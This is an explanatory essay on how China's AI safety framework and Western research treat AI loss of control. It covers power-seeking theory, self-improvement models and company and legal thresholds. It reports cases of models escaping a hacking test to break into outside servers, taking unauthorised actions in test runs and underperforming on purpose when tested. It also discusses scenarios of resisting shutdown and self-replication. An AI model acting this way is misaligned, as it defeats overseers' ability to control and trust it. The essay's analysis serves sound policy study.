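# Loss-of-control risks in China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

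## The framework, its authors and the terms it uses

The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 is a Chinese policy document that classifies the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and recommends ways to manage them. TC260, China's standards committee for cybersecurity, released it on 14 September 2026 in Jinan, at the opening ceremony of the country's annual Cybersecurity Week. Framework 1.0 came out on 9 September 2024 and Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025.

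TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) starts from the observation that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. The committee warns that this change makes cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale, and that harm can spread from computer networks into the physical world. In the longer term, it is concerned about losing control of AI. According to the preface, AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and people may be unable to foresee or control the speed and direction of that progress. The committee calls for "attention and vigilance" on this point. It treats an escape from human control as a possibility, and one of the framework's five principles is to keep AI under human control at all times.

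### Who wrote it

TC260 stands for National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity. It belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, the government agency for technical standards. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, describes it as the country's key body for cybersecurity standards. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, guided the work on the framework. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice of the release, names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own Data and Technology Support Centre as two of the drafting bodies. Other research institutes and companies took part, but the notice does not name them.

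The CAC thus contributed to the text both as the guiding authority and through its own staff. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC uses the committee's technical strength and the framework's yearly updates to stay influential.

Some of the language comes from higher up. The preface describes the framework as part of a search for answers to four "questions of the times", which Xi Jinping, China's leader, raised at the 2026 World AI Conference. Zhong (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary whose title asks who should take the blame if AI gets out of control, lists the four:

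- how people should live with machines that begin to think
- how to guarantee safety once algorithms take part in decisions
- how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics
- how everyone can benefit when divides are widening

Zhong's commentary appeared on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, on 24 July 2026, seven weeks before the framework's release. It contains the framework's sentence about keeping AI under human control word for word, so TC260 did not coin that sentence.

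### Why a non-binding text matters to companies

Framework 3.0 is guidance and has no legal force. In an interview on state television, Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, gave two reasons why companies might still act on it (CCTV News, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). Supervisors can use the framework as a yardstick when they examine a company, so the company had better meet it beforehand. A company that follows the recommendations voluntarily also earns more trust from its users. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), which prints parts of the interview in English, uses "benchmark" instead of "yardstick".

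Wen is a legal scholar, not a regulator, and the interview includes no example of a supervisor using the framework this way. People closer to the drafting give the argument some support. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a three-layer assessment system in which companies assess themselves, outside parties verify the results, and regulators re-check a sample. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, a trade body, describes another route, in which the alliance can bring AI users and security vendors together to write association standards, and even industry or national ones.

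That second route may matter more in the long run, because the committee that publishes the framework also produces standards. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, called Framework 2.0 a "standards roadmap", meaning a plan for future technical standards.

Testing is still patchy. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's support centre, told CCTV News that China urgently needs routine professional tests for polluted training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of a model's safety guardrails. A supervisor can cite a recommendation on these risks but may have no standard test to check whether a company has followed it.

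### What the document contains

The Chinese text runs to 48 pages, and an English version follows in the same file. The committee's five principles come after the preface. They are to tolerate innovation while maintaining a minimum level of safety, match measures to the level of risk and revise them often, combine technical and managerial measures, cooperate internationally, and make AI trustworthy in use while preventing loss of control.

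Part two sorts the risks into three classes, and TC260 derives each class from a different view of what AI is:

- As a technology, AI has flaws in its models, algorithms, data and computing facilities. These are the *inherent* risks, such as false output or poisoned training data.
- As a tool, it can fail in use, and people can misuse it. These *application* risks include separate headings for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by planning and using tools, with little human direction), for robots and other AI with a body, and for cyberattacks.
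- As a science that imitates and extends human intelligence, AI affects social structures, the environment, culture and ethics. These are the *derivative* risks, and here the committee places the possibility that AI escapes human control.

The other two classes also include related dangers. Under inherent risks, TC260 describes models that break rules to finish a task, and under application risks, it describes agents that launch cyberattacks on their own initiative while pursuing a legitimate goal. A reader who read only the section on derivative risks, about two pages in the Chinese text, would miss both.

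Part three sets out technical countermeasures for each class of risk. Part four covers governance: overall policy design, the capacity to govern, supervised trials of new products, stronger management and wider consensus. Part five gives guidelines to four groups: model developers, those who build and deploy applications, application operators and users.

Three appendices follow the main text. Appendix 1 explains how to grade a risk. The main dimensions, already named in the principles, are the setting in which a system works, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Appendix 2 is a risk management framework for agents, and Appendix 3 lists basic principles for trustworthy AI. In Chinese, the appendix on agents is nine pages long, compared with three for grading and two for trustworthy AI. This fits Wen's view that agents are the main difference between this version and the earlier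 ones.

### Loss of control and the four behaviours

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Chinese writers call this *shikong* (失控), a word they apply to events of very different scale. TC260's fifth principle concerns agents whose behaviour gets out of control, which could describe a single botched task, while TC260's account of derivative risks concerns AI that breaks away from human control, a danger to society at large.

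Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, uses a separate term for events less serious than loss of control. In Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026), Hu defines "overstepping" (*yuejie*) as an AI system going beyond its task or permissions, getting around safety constraints and doing things nobody allowed. Hu argues that the overstepping several developers reported in 2026 does not prove that AI in general is out of control, let alone conscious. The distinction is useful because a system can overstep and still stop when someone switches it off.

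Four behaviours bear most directly on whether people keep control.

*Resource acquisition* means that an AI system obtains computing power, money, access rights or data that nobody granted it. In July 2026, for example, the American company OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a hacking test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in search of material about the test.

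*Self-replication* means that an AI system makes a working copy of itself without human help. For example, a model might copy its own parameters to a rented server and run them there. The copy needs a machine to run on, so self-replication outside a laboratory will usually involve resource acquisition too.

*Power-seeking* means that an AI system tries to gain or keep influence over its surroundings, including the people who oversee it. An agent running a company's network would be seeking power if it removed the administrators' right to shut it down.

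*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the next round of research. *当AI开始“越界”，国际社会如何扎紧安全藩篱* (Cao, 2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, sees a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 AI systems will be able to create their own "offspring" without human intervention. Developers may want recursive self-improvement and direct it themselves, so it need not break any rule. The danger is its speed, because people may be unable to check one generation of systems before the next arrives.

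None of these definitions requires malice. Zhong illustrates this with a thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a very capable AI has one goal, to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes more and more raw material, land and energy, and removes whatever stands in its way, until the planet is a dead rock covered in paperclips. Zhong concludes from this that even if every sentence an AI system produces is safe, hundreds or thousands of small operations can still add up to a result that its designers never imagined.

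### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Evidence about the four behaviours concerns either ability or tendency. Ability is whether a system could copy itself or break into a server if it tried, and testers measure it by telling the model to do so and removing obstacles. Tendency is whether the system does such things when nobody has asked it to, so testers give it some other task and watch how it goes about it. Hu wants testers to measure both what a model can do and whether it stays within its limits.

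The break-in at Hugging Face yielded evidence of both ability and tendency. Zhong recounts that OpenAI had relaxed the models' safety restrictions to find the upper limit of their hacking skill, but had still forbidden direct access to the internet. The models showed ability by getting out and into another company's servers, and because this broke the rule, it is also evidence of tendency, though only under test conditions. Hu cautions that some tests run without the safeguards that protect the public versions of a model, so their results do not directly measure the risk of everyday use.

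Tendency also includes how often a model behaves in a given way. Cao reports that in a British series of 122 test runs, models from Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions in 10, or about 8%. A single run without such actions would therefore have proved little. Hu notes that a model may recognise that an action is risky and still take it, so the ability to recognise risk does not show that a model will avoid it.

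Ability and tendency are hard to measure separately. According to TC260, some models have deliberately performed worse once they detected they were being tested. A low score on an ability test may therefore mean that the model cannot do the task, or that it tends to hide its ability.

### The word *anquan* and other problems of translation

The Chinese title of the framework contains the word *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security. In English, safety is mostly about accidents and unintended harm, while security is mostly about attackers and enemies. The cover of Framework 3.0 translates *anquan* as "Safety" in the title and as the "security" in "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. Some translators keep both words, as in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese writing about AI.

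The breadth of the word *anquan* helps explain why TC260's list of risks can look oddly mixed in English. Besides models that invent facts or disobey their users, the list includes hackers who tamper with training data, and countries that use export controls to cut off the supply of chips and software. Few English speakers would call export controls an "AI safety" issue, since they concern trade and national security. They fit the category in Chinese because the term for "national security", *guojia anquan*, contains the same word.

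The official English text uses two names for the third class of risk. In the table of contents, the section describing these risks is called "Secondary safety risks from AI", while the section on safeguards refers to "derivative safety risks". The Chinese text uses *yansheng* (衍生) in both places, so both names refer to the same class. "Derivative" is the better choice because "secondary" could suggest that these risks matter less.

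The framework uses "sandbox" in two senses. In the chapter on governance, it means a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which new products run under relaxed rules. In the discussion of agents that carry out cyberattacks, it means a test sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain a model during a test.

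## How Western researchers and laws describe loss of control

Western researchers first described loss of control in theory, decades before any AI system was capable of it. Their argument partly concerned machines that design better machines. They also tried to explain why a system with a harmless goal might still gather resources, resist shutdown and work against its overseers.

### From Good to Bostrom

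The idea of recursive self-improvement goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The argument leaves open how fast machines would improve and whether the improvement would eventually stall.

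The part about goals comes from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that, "unless explicitly counteracted", sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources. For example, a computer whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play once someone turns it off. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reports that a nine-year-old nephew followed this reasoning easily, while some lecture audiences reacted with fury.

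In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom, whose paperclip example appears in Zhong's commentary, divided the case into two claims. One, the *orthogonality thesis*, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A very intelligent system could therefore have calculating the digits of pi as its only final goal.

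The other claim is the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Some intermediate goals help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists five of these instrumental goals:

- *Self-preservation*: an agent that still exists next year can do more next year for its goal.
- *Keeping its final goals unchanged*: if someone rewrites the agent's goals, it will stop working towards the present ones.
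- *Cognitive enhancement*: better reasoning leads to better decisions, whatever the decisions are about.
- *Better technology*: more efficient methods get more of what the agent values out of the same inputs.
- *Resources*: matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost any project, including backups and defences.

This list includes resource acquisition and cognitive enhancement, which is close to self-improvement. Self-replication follows less directly. Bostrom thinks a software agent might care little whether any particular copy of it survives, as long as something continues to pursue its goals, because software can make exact copies of itself. The list does not include power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that later writers made power central because survival, resources, information and better reasoning all increase an agent's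 power to achieve its goals.

A modest goal may not remove the incentive to gather resources. Bostrom imagines a system that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to keep checking the count, as long as it has no better use for them. But an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for more intelligence of its own. Gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to exploit them easily, or that faces competitors of similar strength. The paper's most dramatic conclusions concern a superintelligence with no serious rivals and apply only partly to weaker systems.

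Bostrom also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests that the machine has an urge. People do not have a drive to fill out tax returns, but most do it because failing to would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

### The argument premise by premise

Instrumental convergence is one step in a longer argument. The best-known full version comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets it out as six claims about the period up to 2070:

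1. *Possibility*: it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and act as agents.
2. *Incentives*: there will be strong incentives to build them.
3. *Alignment difficulty*: it will be much harder to build systems with the right goals than systems with the wrong goals that still look attractive to deploy.
4. *Power-seeking*: some of these misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
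5. *Disempowerment*: the problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. *Catastrophe*: this loss will be an existential catastrophe, one from which humanity does not recover.

The conclusion depends on all six claims. In Carlsmith's original, each claim is conditional on the ones before it, so moderate doubts compound. Someone who gives each claim a probability of 80% would give the conclusion about 26%. Companies already build and sell agents, so *Incentives* now needs little defence and *Possibility* has become a question of degree. Most of the dispute is about alignment difficulty and power-seeking, and both rely on instrumental convergence.

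Thorstad objects that an agent may be unlikely to pursue something even if it would be useful for its goals. Money would help most people with most of their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. An AI system might likewise have several goals that constrain each other. Even an agent that pursues power might pursue only a little. The argument requires the much stronger claim that many agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity.

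Defenders reply that training can go wrong in ways that produce badly misaligned goals. Developers may reward the wrong thing. For example, an agent rewarded for seeing as few dry tomato plants as possible put a bucket over its head. A goal may also fit the training environment but fail elsewhere. One agent learned to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Developers may not notice such problems, because large models are hard to interpret and a system with bad goals would have a reason to hide them.

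Thorstad accepts that some misalignment will occur but doubts it will be extreme. Many of the examples come from very simple systems, whereas a language model has a broad grasp of what people mean. Thorstad told OpenAI's model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence of how a model would act, though, given Hu Naying's point that a model may take a risk it recognises.

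Tarsney takes a position in between, arguing that power is a convergent instrumental goal in a real sense, but that this often predicts little because many of an agent's options cannot be ranked by power without knowing the agent's goals. For example, whether a fortune or a seat in parliament gives someone more power depends on what they want to do. The prediction improves when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, since that would serve almost any goal. The argument is therefore strongest for the most capable systems, which nobody has yet been able to observe.

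### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the agent's world as a Markov decision process, a finite set of states with actions that move the agent between them. A reward function R gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time, with a reward t steps ahead weighted by γ^t. Because γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1, later rewards count for less, though an agent with γ close to 1 is patient and discounts them only slightly.

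Power here means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure the power of a state s, the researchers work out how much reward an optimal agent could collect from there, and average the result over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent collects starting from s, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent cannot influence. The factor in front turns the total into roughly an average per step, so it does not grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

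Suppose, for example, that an agent can enter either a shutdown state, which it can never leave, or a room with two positions. In the room, it can stay where it is or move to the other position. The reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1.

- In the shutdown state the agent receives the same reward R at every step. V − R then equals R × γ / (1 − γ), the factor in front cancels, and the power of the state is the average value of R, or 1/2.
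- In the room the agent goes to the position with the higher reward and stays there. The power is the average of the higher of two random numbers, which is 2/3.

The room gives the agent more power because it offers a choice. If the agent is very patient, shutdown is its best option only when the shutdown state has the highest reward of the three states, which happens in one case out of three.

The theorem generalises this. Suppose that everything an agent could do from state s′ has a counterpart among the things it could do from s, once the states have been relabelled. Then, for every γ:

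POWER(s, γ) ≥(most) POWER(s′, γ)

"Most" here refers to the versions of a reward distribution produced by shuffling which states get which rewards in every possible way. For any distribution of reward functions, at least as many of these versions give s more power as give s′ more power. Turner and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, an action that keeps more options open is optimal for most of the shuffled versions. For an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, most reward functions therefore favour avoiding shutdown, because shutdown is a single state with no way out.

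*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) works through an even simpler count, using the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man can go left and die, or go right and get either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death gets the 10 in two of them and a fruit gets it in the other four, so staying alive is optimal in four of the six cases.

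These results depend on strong assumptions: the environment is finite and has the right kind of symmetry between its parts, and the agent can see all of it and acts optimally. Turner and colleagues count every shuffled reward function equally, though they acknowledge that developers do not choose rewards at random. They conjecture, but have not proved, that patient agents will take resources from others.

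It is also not true by definition that optimal agents seek power. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains a counterexample in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The second action is nevertheless more likely to be optimal, with probability 2/3 against 1/3 for the first.

### Whether the theorem applies to trained models

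Real models are not optimal planners. They learn habits from training, and they do not necessarily try to maximise the reward that shaped those habits. Turner and Tadepalli make this last point too, but argue that what matters is whether a decision-making process is *retargetable*, not whether it is optimal. A process is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

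Let A be a small set of outcomes and B a larger one, and let θ stand for the settings, such as the reward function used in training. The process is retargetable from A to B if some way of shuffling the settings always turns a preference for A into a preference for B. At least as many settings then lead to B as to A. If n such shuffles all give different results, at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A.

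In the game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the player starts with five possible actions. If A contains one of them and B the other four, an agent that picks the action with the highest reward will choose from B under at least four times as many reward functions as from A. The theorem does not apply to a program that always picks the action in A, whatever its settings, because that program is not retargetable.

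In the same game, an early learning algorithm called DQN never found its way out of the first room, so no choice of reward could make it go anywhere else. Better algorithms explore more of the game, and developers can direct them towards more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive training methods will generally be more retargetable. If so, the flexibility that makes an AI system useful would also make power-seeking more likely. They also name cases in which the result is not a concern, such as when the system's goals align with human interests.

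The reply addresses optimality but still relies on counting settings. Thorstad challenges this counting with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the world, so by the theorem's logic most agents should go there and stay. If they would, creating a Dreamland would be an easy way to make AI safe. But if agents would stay away because all the sheep-counting states are equally pointless, then the number of states is not a good guide to what agents do.

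Thorstad adds that an agent acts on its actual values, not on shuffled versions of them. The theorem would predict the behaviour of real systems only if training were about as likely to produce one shuffle as another, which nobody has shown. Avoiding shutdown is also much less than disempowering humanity. Shutdown avoidance would matter a great deal in a system already trying to take over, but it does not show that a system would try.

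The objections are valid if the theorem is read as a forecast of how models will behave, but it is still useful as a warning. When staying switched on and keeping options open help with most tasks, a developer cannot assume that a model will be indifferent to them. Tests on current systems are better evidence of how often real models pursue these things than a count of possible reward functions.

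### A simple model of self-improvement

Good's argument raises the question of how fast an AI could improve itself. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes this as a question about the growth rates of "cognitive reinvestment", in which an AI uses its intelligence to become more intelligent. As when an investor puts profits back into a business, the rate of growth depends on the return.

Suppose that each doubling of research effort yields r doublings of capability, and that AI does all the research, so research effort grows in step with capability. An initial doubling of effort then produces r doublings of capability in the first round. These increase research effort by r doublings, which produce r × r doublings of capability in the second round, and the third round produces r × r × r.

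| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Capability after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.5 | 1.5 doublings (×2.8) | 2.25 doublings (×4.8) | 3.4 doublings (×10.4) | about 140 times the start |
| r = 1 | 1 doubling (×2) | 1 doubling (×2) | 1 doubling (×2) | 8 times the start |
| r = 0.5 | 0.5 doublings (×1.4) | 0.25 doublings (×1.2) | 0.125 doublings (×1.1) | about 1.8 times the start |

Each round brings a bigger improvement than the last when r is above 1, and a smaller one when r is below 1. With r = 0.5, the improvements add up to no more than one doubling, however many rounds follow.

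Critics of the explosion idea name several bottlenecks that could lower r or slow the rounds. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Experiments need chips and electricity, and greater intelligence does not immediately provide more of either. Large training runs take weeks or months, even when a very capable system plans them. Some of the work may also be hard to automate. If a tenth of it still goes at human speed, research as a whole can become at most ten times faster, even if AI does the rest instantly.

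These bottlenecks don't rule out a period of very fast progress, because r could be above 1 for a few rounds and fall later. A few rounds might be enough for people to lose control. In the top row of the table, people who needed one full round to test each new system would be approving systems about five times as capable in the second round and ten times in the third.

### How companies and lawmakers drew lines

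A growth rate is hard to turn into a rule. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards. AI companies have mostly answered with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise to do more. They revise these documents often, so each threshold belongs to its date. In their 2025 versions:

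- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and a higher one for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress.
- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) rated a model "High" if it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical" meant fully automated AI research. One sign of this would be a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months.
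- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) had thresholds for accelerating AI research and for automating it. It also had levels for "instrumental reasoning", which a model reached if it understood its situation well enough, and could act stealthily enough, that the company could not rule out its undermining human control.

All three companies thus set thresholds for self-improvement. Self-replication and resource acquisition had become less prominent since earlier versions. Google DeepMind had a threshold in May 2024 for a model that could acquire resources on its own and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware, but dropped it in the 2025 version. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its threshold for autonomous replication with a checkpoint, a level of general skill that triggers closer testing. OpenAI listed replication, together with acquiring resources and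 resisting shutdown, as a research category, meaning it studied the danger without setting a threshold.

Power-seeking is hard to fit into this scheme because it is a tendency, while the thresholds measure ability. Google DeepMind's levels for instrumental reasoning come closest to covering it, but they concern only whether a model could undermine control.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names more of the behaviours. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security must assess loss of control as one of four specified risks, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists self-replication,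 self-improvement and power-seeking among the possible sources, but does not list resource acquisition separately. It sets no common threshold for any of them, and each company must define and justify its own risk levels.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, starts instead from the harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind. The kinds include a model evading the control of its developer or user, and a model committing a serious crime, such as theft, without meaningful human oversight. The latter would cover some cases of resource acquisition. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

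SB 53 does not list self-replication, power-seeking or self-improvement, but it requires developers to report certain incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These include a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has clearly increased. A company could therefore have to report deception before anyone is harmed.

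### Losing control without a takeover

All these rules focus on models and their capabilities. In January 2025, the first International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defined loss of control more broadly as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The report distinguished active loss of control, in which systems work to undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising that oversight.

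Passive loss of control can begin with sensible decisions. Suppose a bank uses AI to assess loans and has its staff check every result. The system is right more often than the staff, so they check fewer cases, and after some years few of them could assess a loan themselves. Other banks do the same. A bank that went back to full human review would be slower and more expensive than its competitors, so none does. The people in charge can no longer judge the decisions they are responsible for, even though no system has resisted human control.

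Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extended this reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people some leverage. If AI takes over most of this work, that leverage weakens. The effects can also reinforce each other, for example when companies that depend little on human labor use their wealth to influence the laws meant to protect workers.

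This account assumes that people will see their influence shrinking and fail to act together to stop it. Voters and governments have sometimes restrained profitable technologies, and they would have years to react. But each step would bring real benefits, and reversing it would become harder as human skills declined. The account does not require any of the four behaviours or depend on whether AI systems have goals of their own, so neither the theorem about optimal agents nor Thorstad's criticism of it has any bearing here.

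Capability thresholds are poorly suited to this danger. A model of ordinary ability could take over thousands of routine decisions without crossing any threshold, and testing it in isolation would not show how many people had stopped checking its work. Detecting that would require studying who in the organisations that use AI can still overrule a system, how often they do so, and whether the work could continue without it. The two kinds of loss of control can also combine, since a system that did seek power would meet less resistance in a society that had already handed over most of its decisions to AI.

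## China's statements on loss of control from 2024 to early September 2026

TC260 published China's first official scenario for losing control of AI in Framework 1.0, in September 2024. The one-sentence scenario concerns active loss of control, in which an AI system works against the people who oversee it. Within two years, Xi Jinping had called for human control of AI in a major speech, and a CAC official had described loss of control as a danger that had begun to appear.

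### One sentence in Framework 1.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks, the last of which is that AI may become uncontrollable in the future. The committee writes that such an AI might acquire outside resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek external power and try to seize control from humans. It gives no example and does not explain how one of these steps would lead to the next.

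That sentence includes three of the four behaviours, but has self-awareness in place of self-improvement. This is an odd choice if the sentence is about instrumental goals, because Omohundro's chess computer has a reason to stay switched on whether or not it is self-aware. TC260 does not say whether self-awareness would cause an AI to seek power or would just emerge at about the same time.

The official English is also a little blunter than other renderings. It states that "there is a risk" of all this, whereas *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, reports TC260 as saying that it could not be ruled out, which is a weaker claim.

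The committee listed the sentence under "ethical risks", after discrimination and changes to the traditional social order. TC260 matches each group of risks with technical countermeasures, and TC260 (2024) has only two for the ethical group. The first is for developers to filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination, which is unrelated to loss of control. The second is for AI systems in key sectors, such as government and critical infrastructure, to have efficient emergency controls. These might stop a faulty system in a power station, but they would not reach a copy running on someone else's server.

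At the time, Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, welcomed the attention to risks from the most advanced models, but wrote in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that the technical measures "largely lack provisions targeted at these frontier risks". It also credited TC260 with calling for research on explaining how AI systems reach their outputs, and for tracking and sharing information about safety incidents.

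One proposal in the governance chapter comes closer to Western practice. TC260 wanted AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach "a certain threshold" to be registered and to have safety protection from design through maintenance. This resembles a capability threshold, but the committee set no number and did not say which abilities would count.

TC260 also used "loss of control" in Framework 1.0 for more ordinary failures that have nothing to do with an AI seeking power. The committee warned that where AI helps to run finance, energy or traffic, improper use or an outside attack could cause errors, interruptions and loss of control.

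### What Framework 2.0 added and kept

A year later the committee rewrote the sentence. China Daily printed an English version in the article by Jiang, which can be set beside the official English of Framework 1.0:

| Part of the scenario | Framework 1.0 (2024) | Framework 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | "fast development of AI technologies" | "sudden, beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence" |
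| Resources | "autonomously acquiring external resources" | "autonomously acquiring external resources" |
| Copying | "conducting self-replication" | "self-replicating" |
| Self-awareness | "become self-aware" | "developing self-awareness" |
| Power | "seeking for external power" | "seeking external power" |
| Outcome | "attempting to seize control from humans" | "vying with humanity for control" |

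The sudden leap is the only real addition. In 2024 the stated danger came from fast progress in general, which people could watch. A sudden leap would leave them less time to react, and safeguards tested on one generation of systems might not work on the next. TC260 does not say what would cause the leap. The wording fits an unexpected discovery by human researchers just as well as it fits AI improving itself, as in Good's intelligence explosion.

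The framework's preface attributes the update to breakthroughs "beyond expectation", namely reasoning models and small, efficient models that anyone can download. The same phrase appears in the loss-of-control scenario, at least in China Daily's English version. A year of unexpected progress may have led the drafters to include the possibility of a sudden jump.

TC260 almost certainly kept self-awareness in the 2025 scenario, though this is less clear than the table suggests because accounts in English differ. The Straits Times describes the scenario as a leap followed by acquiring resources, replication and seeking power, and doesn't mention self-awareness. But Jiang quotes the clause directly, and Geopolitechs also lists AI self-awareness among the risks in Framework 2.0. A reporter is more likely to leave an item out of a summary than a translator is to invent one.

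The change from seizing control to vying for it probably comes from translation too. Reuters's wording for the 2024 text, "competing with humans for control", is close to China Daily's wording for the 2025 text.

TC260 also reclassified the loss-of-control scenario. Framework 1.0 had two classes of risk, inherent and application, although Geopolitechs says it had three. It treated loss of control as an ethical problem that might arise from using AI. Framework 2.0 added the class of derivative risks, and Jiang discusses the loss-of-control passage under that heading. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European project that follows Chinese standards, the new class covers broad effects of AI on society and the environment, such as lost jobs and pressure on energy supplies.

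Framework 2.0 introduced another meaning of losing control. According to Jiang, TC260 warned that society could lose control of the knowledge behind missiles and weapons of mass destruction. In this scenario, the AI does not act on its own, but extremists get dangerous knowledge from a model that learned it in training or can look it up.

### The new principle and the off switch

Framework 2.0 added a principle that Reuters translates as "trusted application, preventing loss of control". The principles guide the whole document, so this gave loss of control more weight than a single entry in a list of risks would have.

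An appendix on trustworthy AI explains the principle in more detail. Sheehan and Singer report that the appendix puts human control first, saying developers should set up a human control system at critical stages so that people "retain the final decision-making authority". According to Jiang, the appendix also requires value alignment, which means making an AI system's goals match human values.

For extreme situations, TC260 suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control". A circuit breaker halts a system automatically once it passes a limit, and one-click control lets a person stop it at once. Geopolitechs mentions that it could also help if developers were able to roll a model back to an earlier version and operators kept logs of what a system does.

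These tools suit some parts of the scenario better than others. Logs could reveal that an agent was using computing power nobody had given it, and an operator could then switch it off. But switching off or rolling back the developer's version would not stop a copy running on another machine. A person also has to notice the problem and still have working access to the switch, and an AI system that sought power over its overseers would have reason to interfere with both.

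Framework 2.0 introduced a more general tool, a risk-grading scheme with five levels, from low to extremely serious, and the three dimensions that Framework 3.0 still uses. Since a system's intelligence is one of the dimensions, a more capable model could get a higher grade even if it were used for the same task. Sheehan and Singer call the scheme high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", but ten days after publishing Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading.

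### How experts read the change

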